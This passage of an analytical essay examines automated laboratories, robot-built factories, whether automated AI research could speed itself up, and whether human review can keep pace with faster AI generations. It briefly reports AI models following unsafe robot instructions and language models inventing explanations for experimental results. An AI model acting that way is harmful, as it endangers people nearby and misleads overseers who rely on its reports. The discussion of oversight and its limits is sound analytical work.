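| Building | Engineers run the training of new models with help from AI | People and conventional machinery make the drug |
| Adopting | The company's own staff first, then customers if the company releases the model | Regulators, then doctors and patients |

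## AI systems that manufacture: design and production in one loop

A new AI model is software, so a company can use it as soon as training ends. A new drug or battery cell is a physical object, and selling it in quantity usually takes a plant that somebody has to finance, equip and staff. For most technologies, production therefore gives people another chance to delay or refuse an innovation, whoever designed it. AI systems connected to robots and 3D printers are beginning to take over production too.

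### Building as a chance to refuse

Suppose a design loop finds a better electrolyte overnight. Before the battery firm can sell the new cells, its directors must order equipment, a bank must lend the money, the local authority must grant a permit, and workers must agree to run the line. Any of them can ask what the plant is for and can refuse, although most have no interest in judging the technology. The bank, for example, mainly wants to know whether the firm will repay the loan.

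The time it takes to build a factory also gives outsiders a chance to find out about it. According to Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, about as fast as anyone now manages, and most factories take one to two years. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) estimates that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from the laboratory to a commercial product.

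Refusing a permit stops only one plant, and the firm may build it in another country. Refusal also gets harder once the plant is open, because owners who have paid for it want to keep it running. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because changing course becomes much more expensive during construction.

Factories with few workers have existed for decades. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to build other robots, and parts of its production reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. But those robots make products that engineers have already designed. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that traditional industrial robots could neither see nor think, so people had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. A firm using such robots therefore needs its engineers whenever it changes the product. If an AI system could redesign the product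 and reprogram the robots, the firm could change what it makes without its engineers.

### Evolution outside the computer

*Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011) describes what would happen if variation and selection worked on physical objects instead of computer files. In this process, which the paper calls embodied artificial evolution, robots or engineered bacteria would produce altered copies of themselves, and the copies that did well would produce more. Engineers normally finish a design before they manufacture it, but here design and manufacture would become one continuous activity, because each new object would also test a new design.

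An engineer can end an ordinary design loop by stopping the program that runs it. Embodied evolution, as Eiben and colleagues define it, has no such central program. Physical objects reproduce and compete on their own, at different times, and their number can rise or fall. Eiben and colleagues therefore call for a "kill switch" that lets supervisors shut down a population that is growing out of control or developing unwanted features. Researchers could instead keep the objects in a sealed laboratory, but that would rule out uses outside it, such as bacteria that eat spilled oil.

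People would also need to steer the process while it ran. Eiben and colleagues suggest that supervisors could choose which objects reproduce, as animal breeders do, or alter what the objects pass on, as genetic engineers do. Supervisors would also need a "freeze switch", which detects when the objects have the required properties and stops further evolution without destroying them. Bacteria eating an oil spill, for example, could keep eating the oil after their evolution stopped, whereas killing them halfway through would leave the rest in the sea.

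Freezing the design would probably be easier with robots than with bacteria, because a robot factory could keep copying its current design, while bacteria can mutate whenever they divide. In either case, somebody has to define the required properties beforehand, and the switch cannot protect people from a harmful property that nobody thought to check for.

A useful system would also have to evolve quickly. Eiben and colleagues write that tiny medical robots should adapt to a patient's body within hours, while people could wait months for robots on Mars to develop a good design. A supervisor who needs a day to assess each new generation could keep up with the Mars robots but not the medical ones.

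In 2011, nobody knew how a robot could make basic parts such as motors, gears and microchips to copy itself. As of 2022, real robots still did not seem able to reproduce and evolve, according to Nitschke and Eiben. Researchers usually let robots evolve in simulation and then built only the best one. The evolution of physical robots remains a proposal, but laboratories have already automated a smaller loop, in which machines make a sample, measure it and choose what to make next.

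### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that chooses experiments. In a laboratory that makes new solid materials, one round works roughly as follows:

1. **Choosing a target.** The software picks a compound that calculations predict to be stable.
2. **Writing a recipe.** It proposes ingredients and a temperature, based on published experiments and its own earlier results.
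3. **Making.** Robotic arms mix the powders and heat them in a furnace.
4. **Measuring.** An instrument fires X-rays at the sample, and the pattern in which they scatter indicates which compounds it contains.
5. **Learning.** The software compares the result with its prediction and selects the next experiment.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for the last step. The software should choose the experiment with the highest value of

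expected usefulness + η × information − λ × cost − κ × risk

where η, λ and κ are weights. Suppose a familiar electrolyte scores 5 for usefulness, 1 for information, 1 for cost and 0 for risk, while an unusual one scores 6, 3, 1 and 2. If all the weights are 1, the unusual electrolyte wins by 6 to 5. If the firm doubles the weight on risk, it loses by 4 to 5. Whoever sets the weights therefore influences every later choice without approving any single experiment. They do not control risks that the software fails to estimate.

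The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that errors in the analysis had led the A-Lab team to claim new materials when it had discovered none. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended the results, but Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could analyse the samples better.

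Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in their 2026 *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand. This confirmed the software's analysis of 36, while the evidence on the other four was inconclusive. So the laboratory made about 62% of its original targets, down from the 71% first reported. That is still impressive for a machine working without a chemist, but it does not show that the machine can discover new compounds.

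The 17 days of experiments took more than two years to correct. Robots had made real samples and taken real measurements, so the mistakes were in how people and software interpreted them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem with language models, which can run an experiment correctly and then invent an explanation for the result. If the laboratory uses that explanation to choose its next experiments, it can run many misguided ones before a chemist reads the paper.

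Newer laboratories are faster and cover more fields. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a robotic system that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide, though the paper attributes the team's success to combining automation with human expertise. Carnegie Mellon University has put more than 80 major instruments into a shared robotic laboratory. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier laboratories run by language models that AI can close parts of the research loop within a limited set of equipment, but that nobody has demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended.

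### A laboratory that adds to its own equipment

Most self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers set up for them. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that limit. Their system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, receives a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to its instruments. It builds a simulated copy of the laboratory, called a digital twin, to work out what the robots need to learn. It then practises on the real equipment and saves successful procedures as programs that later experiments can reuse.

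In the main experiment, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under light. People chose the chemistry and approved the plan. The system then wrote a program of 236 commands for a liquid-dispensing machine, and the equipment would not run the program if anyone changed it after the final check. A robotic arm moved the plate of samples between instruments in 19 stages. The plate spent eight hours at 60 °C while another instrument measured the glow. Because the material was already known, the experiment tested whether the system could set up and run the work, not whether it could discover anything.

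In another test, the laboratory needed a holder to keep glass vials in place while a device stirred them. The system designed one and made it on a desktop 3D printer, and a robotic arm fitted it into the device and used it. Ordinarily, a researcher would have asked a workshop for the part, and a technician could have asked what it was for. Nobody would have refused to make this holder, but the test shows how combining design and production can unintentionally remove a chance to refuse.

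Bai and colleagues list many jobs that people still had to do, including preparing the chemical solutions by hand, supplying facts that the sensors could not detect (such as how deep a needle could safely go), and stepping in when AI agents got stuck disagreeing. A person could stop the experiment at any time. The team's larger demonstrations, in which robots carried samples between workstations and across the floors of a building, were only simulated.

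The agents worked too fast for people to inspect everything they did, so Bai and colleagues want the system to run routine checks automatically and call a researcher when something remains unresolved. Force sensors and speed limits can stop a robot from hitting someone, but simulated collision checks do not cover chemical hazards. The laboratory also cannot rely on the AI model to refuse unsafe instructions. The paper cites tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions that a careful technician might have refused.

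### Robots that build robots

A laboratory that prints a plastic holder still depends on other people's factories for its robots, printer and chips. If machines could make all of those things, production could expand without more workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, called this an "industrial explosion" in 2025. They expect AI systems first to direct human workers and later to run factories in which robots build more robots and factories. They estimate that, with today's physical technology, such factories could copy themselves about once a year.

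People cannot manufacture workers, so a firm gains little from a second factory if nobody is free to work in it. Binder argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the labour limit if they were cheap enough. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

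The speed of growth then depends on how much the machines produce compared with what they cost. Suppose a fully automated industrial complex costs $100 billion and includes everything needed to copy itself, from mines to chip plants. After covering its running costs, it produces $90 billion worth of new machines and buildings a year. Of these, $10 billion replace what has worn out and $80 billion enlarge the complex, so it grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. If new machines start producing at once,

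doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.87 years

or a little over ten months. This is shorter than the 15 months that the original machines would need to produce another $100 billion, because the new machines help.

The estimate depends on delays and on what the owners do with the output. If new machines and buildings take six months to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies g = 0.8 × e^(−g/2), because what comes into use today depends on how large the complex was six months ago. The solution is about 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 14 months. If there is no delay but the owners use half of the $80 billion for something else, the complex takes about 21 months to double.

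Binder makes the same kind of calculation for the whole American economy, using official records of about 400 industries that show what they buy from one another and what equipment they hold. The industries have to grow together, since steel mills, for example, need machines that are themselves made of steel. Allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they would in a national emergency and nine months if they never stop. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also lets firms change their production methods to suit robots, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

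Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder measures the economy's size by the output of power and other utilities. If people reinvest half of all output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, the economy doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

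These calculations assume full automation rather than predict it. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to doing everything people can do. He argues that any system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. This is a good reason to think that robots with better control could do skilled work, but weaker evidence that they could do all of it cheaply. In Bai and colleagues' laboratory, some instruments failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell whether a step had worked.

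Binder replies that a few unautomated jobs would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that works only if those workers can learn the remaining task. If it were repairing the machines that make advanced chips, former shop assistants might need years of training, and growth would slow long before production had risen 20-fold.

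### Physical limits and human decisions

Some limits on production come from nature or existing equipment, while others are rules and choices that people could change.

| Limit | Physical part | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Poorer ores take more machinery and energy to mine | Where to allow mines, and which materials to use |
| Energy | Power stations take a lot of equipment to build | Whether to burn coal and gas despite the damage to the climate |
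| Machine tools | There are too few at first, and making more takes other machine tools | Whether to use them for robots or for other goods |
| Chip plants | They need rare and complex equipment | Who may buy that equipment |
| Construction | Concrete has to harden, and heavy parts have to arrive | Permits, inspections and working hours |
| Experiments | Batteries age and diseases develop at their own speed | How much testing to require before use |

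Raw materials would probably not stop the economy's first few doublings. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's calculations, so even large increases in its cost have little effect. Copper is among the harder cases because the copper content of average ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Without fossil fuels, the economy's doubling time would be closer to two years than one. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

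Chips are more disputed. Readers of Binder's first article objected that investors might be unable to double the most advanced chip plants every year, however much they spent. He replied that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his data might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The objection is serious because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and an industry-wide average cannot show how fast ASML could expand.

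More robots can run more experiments at once, but they cannot make a slow experiment finish sooner. A firm with a thousand test chambers can compare a thousand battery electrolytes in the time it takes to test one, but if a cell fails only after a year of charging, the firm needs a year to find that out. If it started selling the cells after a month of testing, its customers would discover the failure.

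People can lose their chances to refuse without voting to give them up. Workers can no longer strike once the factory has no jobs for them. Suppliers and banks lose their say if the complex makes its own machines and funds its growth from its own output. The remaining controls are permits and the owners' decisions about what to build and how much output to reinvest. Binder expects competition to push owners towards reinvesting most of it, since if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier would produce four times as much as its rival.

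Binder doubts that regulation could stop the process because, as Barnett and colleagues also argue, countries that abstained would fall behind. By his figures, governments would probably have some warning, since the first doubling takes about four years and requires power stations and factories that are hard to hide. But thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. At the pace in Binder's example, an automated economy would grow to at least sixteen times its original size in that time.

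## Whether automated research would speed itself up

An automated economy could grow only as fast as its machines could build power stations and factories. AI research could speed up more quickly because its main product is software, which a company can use immediately in the next round of research. Some researchers expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and years of advances take months or less. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that once a machine was smarter than people, there would "unquestionably" be such an explosion. If he was right, the number of human researchers would stop limiting the pace of innovation in at least one field.

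### The argument

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out a detailed version of the argument. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They mostly leave aside better chips, which take years to bring into production, and ask whether better software would be enough. Their argument has four premises:

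1. AI systems can replace the people who do AI research.
2. Better AI systems amount to more researchers, or better ones.
3. This gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or data, holds progress back.

If all four are true, AI progress accelerates without any more people working on it.

The first premise is not yet true. AI systems write most of the code at some companies, but people still set priorities and judge results. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system produced a research paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main programme. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They extrapolate from recent trends that AI systems might carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

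For the second premise, Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing these numbers gives 20 million researchers, and they give a range of 2 million to 200 million. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the estimate assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research and none for customers, and that AI systems as good as the best human researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

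Many people call this process "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Some writers apply the term to any use of AI to improve AI, while others apply it only to research without people or to growth that keeps speeding up (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026). The first is already happening. Because the term is ambiguous, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

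### When growth accelerates

The ideas production function from the Schumpeterian models can show when the third premise holds:

growth of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. As before, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. L is then proportional to A, so it equals kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

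growth of A = θk^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists express the same condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate.

The earlier formula for long-run growth, g = λn/β, helps to explain why. It implies that technology grows r times as fast as the number of researchers. If r is 1.5, a research workforce that grows by 10% a year improves the technology by 15% a year. That improvement doesn't add human researchers, but it enlarges an AI workforce by 15%, which is more than the 10% that produced it, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.8, 10% growth in the AI workforce improves the technology by only 8%, and growth slows down.

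Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 1, β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 87 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
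| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 48 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 12, 8.6, 6.2, 4.5, 3.2 | 35 |

If r is 0.8, AI improves more slowly every year even if machines do all the research. Good was therefore wrong to think that full automation would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that AI does all the research, that the supply of chips doesn't limit it, and that L stays proportional to A. The last assumption makes sense for software that needs less compute to run, but less sense for software that is more capable, because someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues count a doubling in capability as a doubling in researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". This could understate the gain, because one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

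The calculation also keeps r constant, which cannot be right forever, because at r = 1.9 infinitely many doublings would fit into about 43 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The condition can therefore show only whether an acceleration would start, not how far it would go.

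### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages behind these are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If research became fully automated and the first doubling took that long, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

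Ho and Whitfill's results are very uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third interval is entirely above 1, so the data for the other two subfields are compatible with progress that gradually fades.

The 17-month figure also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. At the usual values, between 0 and 1, it would at most double their output. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months. Progress accelerates in all three cases, but a government would have more than twice as long to respond with λ at 0.5 as with λ at 1.40.

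Chan and colleagues discuss several reasons why estimates of r may be wrong. The historical data come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, and some software improvements, such as the design behind modern language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. If some of the gains attributed to researchers also needed more chips, the estimates are too high for a world in which the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates exclude improvements made after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools, and this could make them too low.

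Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who had published in each subfield, which could bias r either way. Economists have mostly tested these equations on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether the equations hold for a research workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 useful experiments a day. If it replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers, it can still run only 100. The new researchers can help only by choosing better experiments or learning more from each. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for the final training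 of its models.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their result depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient software would not solve this problem by itself, because today's experiments would need less computing power, but a company could also train a larger model, which would need larger experiments.

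Experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a million AI researchers might improve these predictions. But a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on this question inconclusive. The objection that experiments must keep growing is probably the most serious one, because it applies even if AI becomes better than people at every research task.

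Companies could also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But this loop depends on power stations, chip plants and lenders, so it is slower than a software-only loop, and more people can refuse to take part. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

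### Some tasks resist automation

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Suppose a research project consists of ten essential tasks, each taking one day, and AI learns to do nine of them a hundred times faster. The project now takes 1.09 days instead of ten, which is about nine times as fast. Making the nine tasks a million times faster would hardly help, because the tenth still takes a day. If people have to do the tenth task, the number of people limits the pace again.

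This limit rises as automation spreads. If the remaining task makes up 5% of the original work instead of 10%, the project can be up to 20 times as fast, and at 1%, up to 100 times. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which research on both software and chips can still accelerate sharply if automation spreads quickly enough. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

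The tenth task is most likely to be judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI may be catching up there too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers made decisions during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the person half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project someone else has set up is easier than choosing the project, so this does not show that AI can do the tenth task.

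The same arithmetic applies to the parts of an AI system. If two programs each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them four times as efficient but can't improve the other, the total cost falls to 62.5% of the original. Further improvements to the first program can never bring the cost below 50%. Some programs also have a natural limit. One that already uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and progress then slows. For the first year, a growth spurt could look much like an intelligence explosion.

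### Training runs take months

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If research became ten times as fast, researchers would make as much progress during a three-month training run as they now make in 30 months. They would have to leave most of what they discovered in that time out of the model being trained, so the AI systems doing the research would not benefit from it until the next model.

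Companies can improve an existing model instead of training a new one each time, either through repeated, shorter rounds of extra training or by giving it better tools. More efficient methods also let them reach a given level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how far these methods can go, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress back. A company that shortened its training runs to three weeks by making its models smaller, for example, might lose some of the ability it was trying to gain.

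This objection suggests a limit on how fast research could accelerate, but it does less to rule out acceleration. Even if each model took three months to produce, each could be a bigger improvement than the one before. People would then have a few months to examine each model before the next, as long as the company did not keep changing it.

### Data could run short

Language models learn from a limited supply of text written by people. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may have nothing useful to show a system that is better than they are.

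In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data. A model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. This method suits AI research fairly well because agents can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It works poorly in biology, where an experiment on a cell culture may take weeks and be expensive and unreliable. So a shortage of data might hardly slow AI research but greatly slow the spread of AI's abilities to other fields.

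Researchers dispute the importance of data even within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages. Companies can filter the same web pages well only once. But they have only begun to learn how to build good practice problems for their models, and AI systems could do much of that work.

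### How strong the feedback is now

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. For the years before that, Cunningham and colleagues use a version that also takes account of how much AI helps. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and reason as follows:

1. **Returns to research.** Both the efficiency of AI software and the resources that companies put into research have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
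2. **From efficiency to ability.** Doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. **From ability to research.** For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double the amount of effective research. That works out at about 15% more research for each point.

They then estimate how much research has increased. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. On these figures, the feedback has a little under 60% of the strength it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers exaggerated, but also that the gain per point is rising.

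Changing one input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. In that case, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research resources may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth would lower r and raise the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

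Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, is much more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated on the blog Noahpinion that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies about 1.7 times. Naam accepts that AI will probably do research on its own eventually, but he expects diminishing returns to prevent an explosion unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

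Naam supports his view with OpenAI's data on its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They could maintain an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. Based on GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores, Naam would have expected it to manage tasks of about four hours, or 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but METR has found a similar gap. According to its *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in a standard programming benchmark.

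Naam gives strong evidence that AI cannot yet replace researchers. This is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because AI can speed up research without working alone. An assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still halve the time a project takes. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain comes from this kind of assistance.

### What changed after METR's assessment

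METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

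The 15 September version of the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues predates this evidence, and METR's list of notes up to 16 November contains no follow-up. Their method can still be used to interpret the new evidence roughly. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from its best internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would meet the original threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But these reports come from informal polls, which are too weak to show that Anthropic has reached the threshold.

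Naam remains unconvinced. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that between June and October the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. He uses data from OpenAI and Google, and says Anthropic has not published anything as detailed. He and METR have therefore studied different companies, and both could be right about the ones they studied.

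A doubled pace is not by itself evidence of an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that people often confuse: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will keep accelerating after that. He considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation is nearer than he had thought, and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Cotra writes that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds rather than being a one-time boost.

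*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. The ratio works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. An outbreak sustains itself when each infected person infects more than one other, even while there are few cases. Below one, it fades, although travellers may still bring in many cases for a while. Similarly, AI progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and it can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it speed up. People who watch only the pace may therefore raise a false alarm or notice the change late. To do better, they would need to know how much each new model adds to the research on the next, which only the companies know.

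### Faster AI progress and faster innovation

Even an intelligence explosion would not speed up all innovation equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. A model could become extremely good at making training programs efficient but hardly better at designing batteries. The feedback depends only on the narrow abilities, so AI research could accelerate with little effect on most industries.

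A narrow acceleration would probably include other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. It could also broaden. For instance, an AI system optimizing only for higher test scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would be useful in almost any field.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small gains, and new technologies often take years to affect productivity. But AI models improved greatly over the same period, so faster AI progress doesn't lead to equally fast innovation elsewhere.

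Suppose a battery firm needs three attempts to find a good electrolyte, and each attempt takes four months of design and 20 months of testing, for a total of six years. An AI system that designs instantly would reduce the total to five years. One that also gets the recipe right at the first attempt would reduce it to 20 months. Better AI could therefore speed up this kind of innovation considerably, mainly by avoiding failed attempts, but the firm would still need 20 months for one round of testing. Chan and colleagues similarly accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still need time to run experiments, set up supplies of special materials and comply with regulations.

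Such differences between fields would also affect the direction of innovation. If software improves ten times as fast as before and batteries improve twice as fast, software will make up a larger share of each year's innovations, even if nobody has decided to favor it.

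## What human decisions need when innovation runs faster

People lose control over innovation when they learn of a change too late, cannot understand it well enough to decide, or can no longer put their decision into effect. A faster pace can cause any of these failures, but it does not always do so. Clothing chains change their stock every few weeks, and their managers still control what they sell, because a manager can judge a shirt in a minute and withdraw it the next day.

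### Decision time and generation time

Whether people can keep up with a new technology depends on how long they take to examine it, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision, compared with how soon its next generation arrives.

Suppose a government panel reviews each new AI model from the day a company starts using it. The panel tests the model for four weeks and deliberates for six, and withdrawing a rejected model takes another two, for a total of 12 weeks. If a new generation arrives every 26 weeks, the panel finishes 14 weeks before the next one. If one arrives every five weeks, the company is already using the third model by the time the panel withdraws the first.

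A single panel would also build up a backlog. If it reviewed every model in order, it would finish its fourth review in week 48, after the tenth model had arrived. Three panels could cover every model, but each decision would still come two generations late, because extra panels do not shorten a review. Faster testing would not be enough either. If computers cut the four weeks of tests to a day, the other eight weeks of the review would still take longer than a generation.

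A late decision still has some value, since a fault in the first model may also be present in the third. But the fault is harder to remove by then, especially if each model helps develop the next. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that flaws that reach a trained model may go undetected, and that they are expensive to fix because the company has to retrain the model.

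The government could instead forbid companies to use a model before the panel approves it. If developers need each model to build the next, the rule has these effects:

| Time to develop a generation | New generations during a 12-week review without the rule | Time per generation with the rule | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 0 | 38 weeks | 1.5 times |
| 13 weeks | 0 | 25 weeks | 1.9 times |
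| 5 weeks | 2 | 17 weeks | 3.4 times |

The rule restores the panel's control at any pace. But the same 12 weeks delay much more progress when development is fast, so the company has more reason to lobby against the rule or evade it.

The five-week case is hypothetical. Today's training runs take three months or more, so it would require shorter runs or repeated improvements to an existing model. But it matches a calculation by Chan and colleagues that if AI progress became ten times as fast, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. More than two years' worth of progress at today's pace would then happen during a 12-week review.

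### How long a real decision takes

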